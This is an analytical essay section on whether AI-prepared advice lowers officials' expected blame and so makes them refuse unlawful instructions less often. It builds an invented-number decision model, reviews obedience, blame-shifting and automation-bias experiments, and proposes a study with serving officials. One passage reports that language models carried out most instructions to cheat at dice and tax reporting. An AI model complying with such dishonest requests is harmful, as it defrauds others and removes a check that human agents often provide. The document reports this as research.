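Expecting less blame for following AI advice will make officials refuse less often only if fear of blame is one of their reasons for refusing. Premise 4 assumes that it is, and assumes the same about felt responsibility. A proper test would give officials a wrongful instruction, vary whether an AI or a person had prepared it, ask how much blame they expected, and record who refused. No published experiment appears to do this. In the closest experiments, a machine is in charge and people obey it about as often as they obey a person, or less often, so the results don't support the argument.

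### When fear of blame would tip the decision

A simple model shows how much a change in blame could matter. Suppose the benefits official cares only about blame and her career. She thinks there is a chance q that people will later judge the list wrongful. If they do, she expects blame F for having followed it. If she refuses and the list turns out to have been proper, she expects blame R. Refusing also costs her c in lost promotions and goodwill, whether or not she was right. She refuses when

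q × F > (1 − q) × R + c

or, rearranged, when q is higher than

(R + c) / (F + R)

The following numbers are all invented:

| What changes | F | R | c | She refuses when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 |
| AI advice lowers the blame for following | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Observers think she abdicated her duty to decide | 66 | 40 | 10 | 0.47 |
| AI advice raises the blame for refusing | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.55 |
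| Superiors punish refusal more | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |

Lowering F by 10 points changes the decision only for officials who put the chance between 0.50 and 0.56, not for those who are fairly sure either way. The third row uses the tentative American finding that people blame a judge for relying on an algorithm. In that row, AI advice makes refusal more likely.

A ten-point change in career harm moves the threshold for refusing almost twice as far as a ten-point change in blame for following the advice. This is because the official suffers the career harm every time she refuses, but is blamed for following only if somebody judges the list wrongful.

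If she is certain that people will condemn the list, q is 1 and she refuses whenever F is greater than c, the harm to her career from refusing. When c is 10, she refuses whether F is 60 or 50. When c is 55, lowering F from 60 to 50 would lead her to sign instead. So a modest drop in blame should matter for a plainly unlawful list mainly in agencies where refusing is almost as damaging as getting caught.

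However, the official may be sure that a list is unlawful but unsure whether anyone will find out. If she thinks there is about an even chance that the public will ever hear of it, q is near 0.5, and a small drop in blame could change her mind.

### Orders from a machine

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, cite earlier research suggesting that people reject discriminatory instructions from AI managers. In the experiments on that question, participants played personnel officers who had to cut an employee's pay by up to $5,000. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the pay by $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably miss more work. On average, participants moved 31 per cent of the way from their own figure towards the instructed one when the supervisor was a person, and 24 per cent when it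 was a computer program. In a later version, where participants believed they were setting a real stranger's bonus, the averages were 40 and 29 per cent.

This is the closest to a direct test, and its result is evidence against the argument's conclusion. But the program was a boss with power over participants' promotions, whereas officials are free to ignore AI advice. The experiments didn't measure how much blame participants expected from anyone outside the firm. They also recorded how far people moved rather than whether they refused, so an average of 24 per cent could mean that everyone gave in a little or that about a quarter gave in completely.

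Xu and colleagues studied recommendations to do good in six scenario experiments with 1,642 people. In the first, a supervisor recommended 416 hours of volunteering a year. Participants moved 67 per cent of the way towards that figure when the supervisor was human and 34 per cent when it was an AI. The difference was barely statistically significant, and responses to the AI varied very widely. A second experiment, about walking for charity, found a smaller gap, with 64 per cent for the human and 45 per cent for the AI.

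Their explanation is more useful here than the volunteering result. They found that people worried less about being judged by an AI supervisor, and that this partly accounted for the weaker compliance. If they are right, returning a list to software may be easier than returning it to a caseworker who spent a week on it and sits across the corridor. In the model, AI advice might then lower both the blame for following (F) and the burden of refusing (c). If F fell from 60 to 50 and c fell from 10 to 5, the threshold would stay at 0.50 (45/90). But c wouldn't fall if a minister wanted the list signed whoever had drawn it up.

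Studies with robots resemble classic obedience research more closely. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* compares a robot with a human in the experimenter's role. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, such studies now use only the first ten shock buttons, and two people in each group withdrew. Four refusals are too few to tell whether people find a robot easier or harder to defy.

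In a related study, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 63 per cent of participants obeyed a robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. The task was tedious rather than harmful, so the result is little evidence of when people refuse for reasons of conscience, but it suggests that a machine has somewhat less authority than a person.

### Handing over a choice to avoid punishment

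There is better evidence that people change their behaviour to avoid punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put Swiss students in groups of four to share 20 points, with each point worth 3 Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. In some versions, the first player could instead hand the choice to the second. In some versions, one of the two disadvantaged players could also pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

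| What the first player did | No handing over, no punishment | No handing over, punishment | Handing over, no punishment | Handing over, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair split | 35% | 63% | 17% | 28% |
| Chose the unfair split | 65% | 38% | 66% | 17% |
| Handed over the choice | – | – | 17% | 56% |
| Group ended with the fair split | 35% | 63% | 20% | 61% |

Each column covers between 32 and 36 first players, and rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more than 100.

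The first two columns support the part of premise 4 about blame. When nobody could hand over the choice, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair choices from 35 to 63 per cent. When first players could hand it over, most did, and far fewer chose fairly themselves. They were right to expect this to protect them, since first players lost 4.27 points on average for choosing the unfair split themselves, but only 1.31 if they had handed over the choice and the second player had been unfair. In that case, the second player lost 3.96.

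Students handed over the choice more often with practice. When other students played ten rounds of the version that allowed both handing over and punishment, they handed over 53 per cent of choices in the first five rounds and 66 per cent in the last five. If a recommendation really does protect officials, they might learn this from experience too.

Bartling and Fischbacher also replaced the second player's decision with a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. First players who used the die and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points, about a third less than the 4.64 lost by those who chose it directly. Handing the decision to a person cut the punishment by more than two thirds. This fits the suspicion that people can shift less blame onto machines than onto other people, though an AI adviser might take more blame than a die because it is much more like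 a responsible agent.

Unlike an official who refuses, a first player who chose the fair split in the game defied no one, because nobody had told them to be unfair. A player who handed over the choice also gave it up, whereas an official who takes advice still has to sign. The first player is more like an agency head who lets a deputy decide which payments to stop.

The last row of the table shows that groups ended up with the fair split about as often when first players could hand the decision to a second player as when they could not, because second players chose fairly 60 per cent of the time. First players who handed over the decision gave it to someone who also had a conscience and could also be punished.

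### Accountability and careless errors

Research on pilots and automated aids comes closer to showing what happens when people have to answer for following a machine. In a study for NASA that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that told them what to do. Six times, the aid gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted. Participants knew those instruments were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't. Students with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one person followed none.

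Automation bias is the habit of acting on an automated cue instead of checking the other evidence. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tried social accountability as a remedy. In a thesis, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance.

If making people answerable improves their performance, making them less answerable might worsen it. If the benefits official expected readers to forgive a bad list, she might open fewer files and so miss more of the 30 people who still qualify. But the experiments tested adding accountability, and reducing it, as AI advice does in this case, may not have the opposite effect.

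Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in flight scenarios had no significant effect on their performance. Whether pilots felt accountable for how they flew did seem to matter. That second finding came from an analysis after the fact, and pilots who feel accountable may differ from others in many ways. But serving officials are professionals too, and the result hints that outside pressure adds little for people who already hold themselves to a standard.

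All of these errors were honest mistakes. Accountability can help people notice a problem by making them look harder, but an official who can see that all 50 people on a list are there because they complained about the agency has already noticed the problem. The studies are therefore relevant to the list of 400 with its hidden errors, but hardly relevant to a list she knows is unlawful.

### Cheating through a machine

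In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied people who knew they were doing wrong. Their 597 American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to do it by writing a rule for each number, picking example data for the program to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

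| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| By a program with a goal on a dial | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a false report without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating morally easier. They also measured participants' moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so it is unclear whether people felt less guilty, expected less blame or were simply tempted by the dial.

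A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to use it when it allowed vague instructions, but about half used it whichever kind of program they were offered. So although people used vague instructions as cover when they had the program, the option didn't draw more people to it. Similarly, participants in the German puzzle experiment didn't exploit evaluators' leniency towards algorithms.

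Unlike the benefits official, who receives the machine's output, these participants set its task. The other half of the research, in which people refused dishonest instructions, is more relevant to her for that reason.

Köbis and colleagues had 975 people report die rolls on behalf of other participants, who gave them written instructions. They later repeated this with 869 people and a tax return, where cheating took money from the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, these people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions with the dice and 60 per cent with the taxes.

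The instructions always came from a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would refuse an AI's suggestion less often. It does reveal a way AI could reduce refusals regardless of the official's fear of blame. When caseworkers draw up an unlawful list, each of them can object before it reaches the official. If three caseworkers would each refuse half the time, independently, only one list in eight would arrive without an objection. Replacing them with software that complies removes all three chances to object, even if the official is as brave as before. Real caseworkers influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but this worry seems better founded than the one in premise 4.

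People don't clearly demand worse things of a machine than of a person. In the dice experiment, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax experiment, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, people who were free to choose ordered an average of about 22.5 electric shocks out of 60, whether a human or a robot would deliver them.

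In the same study, an experimenter told 48 participants when to pass on an order for a shock. Thirteen said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim. Refusal is thus common enough in a laboratory for researchers to measure how AI advice affects it.

### Reasons to refuse besides blame

An official may refuse because signing would be wrong, because her profession forbids it or because she could end up in court. In the dice experiment, people who refused instructions to cheat gave up money, even though they had no career at stake or press coverage to fear. If most refusals come from conscience, a change in expected blame shouldn't affect them much.

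Bartling and Fischbacher's game gives a rough idea of how much people act from conscience (or something like it) and how much from fear of punishment. When nobody could punish or hand over the choice, 35 per cent of first players still chose fairly. The threat of punishment added another 28 percentage points. Both motives mattered in the game, and premise 4 is only that blame is part of the reason for refusing. The shares could be very different for officials with a legal duty and a pension.

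The model can include conscience. Let g be the guilt that the official is certain to feel if she signs a list that she knows is unlawful, whether or not anyone finds out. She now refuses when

q × F + g > (1 − q) × R + c

which lowers the threshold to (R + c − g) / (F + R). With the original invented numbers and a g of 20, it is 0.30. If AI advice cuts the blame for following from 60 to 50, the threshold rises only to 0.33. If g is more than 50, she refuses however unlikely exposure is, and blame plays no part.

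In this version, AI advice could also weaken refusal without making the public more lenient. If the advice lowers her guilt from 20 to 10 and leaves F at 60, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a bigger change than the drop in blame produced. The military cadets felt less responsible when working with an AI, which makes this effect plausible. But the people who lied more after AI advice reported no clear drop in guilt, and nobody has measured whether officials feel less guilty about an act they know is unlawful when software proposed it.

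There is also reason to doubt that feeling responsible leads people to refuse. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, an experimenter either asked or demanded that participants kill live bugs in an electric coffee grinder (the killing was staged). More people went ahead when he demanded it. Those who obeyed found it distressing and said they were highly responsible for it. The results count against the common idea that people obey because they hand responsibility to the authority. Feeling responsible didn't stop these participants, though it may have stopped others.

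The public's opinion may matter less to an official than her superior's. The model suggests this too, since every refusal harms her career. Spector, in *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions*, describes research in which employees felt able to refuse an unethical request when they knew that higher management would support them. An agency that reliably protected people who refuse would reduce the career harm, c, to zero. The threshold would then be 0.44, below the 0.50 that applied without AI, even if AI advice had lowered F to 50.

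Superiors can also make officials refuse less. A minister who believes that "the system recommended it" will protect him may press an official harder to sign, so that refusing would damage her career more. She would then refuse less often, even though she expects no leniency for herself. The four-premise argument doesn't cover this possibility, because Premise 3 concerns what the official expects.

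The strongest objection is still that mistaken advice differs from a known wrong. An official who doesn't notice the errors in a list has no reason to refuse it, however much blame she expects. If she trusts the AI's advice, she may also lower her estimate of q and sign because she thinks the list is sound. The bail judges in Kentucky may have followed the new recommendations for a similar reason. An outsider can't tell whether an official signed because she was persuaded or because she felt protected from blame.

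### An experiment with serving officials

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give serving officials an instruction they recognise as improper. The officials could work through a realistic training exercise with ten lists of benefit cases. One list would call for stopping payments to 50 people because they had complained about the agency, although the accompanying rules would clearly state that complaints are no ground for stopping a payment. One group of officials would learn that an AI system had prepared the list, and a second group of equal size would learn that caseworkers had, with all other wording identical. A third group could receive the instruction from a superior without any recommendation, so that researchers could measure the effect of each kind of advice.

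Before deciding, officials would estimate separately how much the public, their superiors and a court would blame them if they signed the list and if they returned it. They would also estimate how likely it was that the list was unlawful and that anyone would find out. These questions might make them think about blame, so the researchers should ask half of the officials only after they decide. The researchers should also ask every official how responsible they felt.

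An official would count as refusing only if she openly returned the list and said it was because the names were selected unlawfully. The researchers would record delays, quiet changes to the names and requests for more information separately. Since officials might return the list for other reasons, such as bad formatting, people who don't know which version each official saw should sort the written reasons.

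Comparing advice from the AI with advice from caseworkers would show whether the source affects how often officials refuse, but not whether expected blame is the cause. To test that, the researchers should also vary expected blame. They could tell some officials, truthfully, that a panel of citizens will review their decisions by name, and promise the others anonymity. If AI advice reduces refusals by lowering expected blame, it should do so mainly among officials who expect the review. If it reduces them just as much among anonymous officials, a weaker sense of responsibility or greater trust in the software would be a better explanation.

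By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 390 officials in each of its two main groups to detect a fall in refusals from 60 to 50 per cent. Testing whether that fall depends on the review would take several times as many. Few agencies could spare so many officials, so researchers would probably have to recruit from several agencies or countries.

Officials might also sign anything in an exercise where no one gets hurt. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoids this problem by having volunteers take turns as agent and victim, with real, mildly painful shocks and no cover story. A version for officials could use money instead. Each list would name other participants, who would really lose a small payment if the official signed. Everyone would know this and agree to it beforehand.
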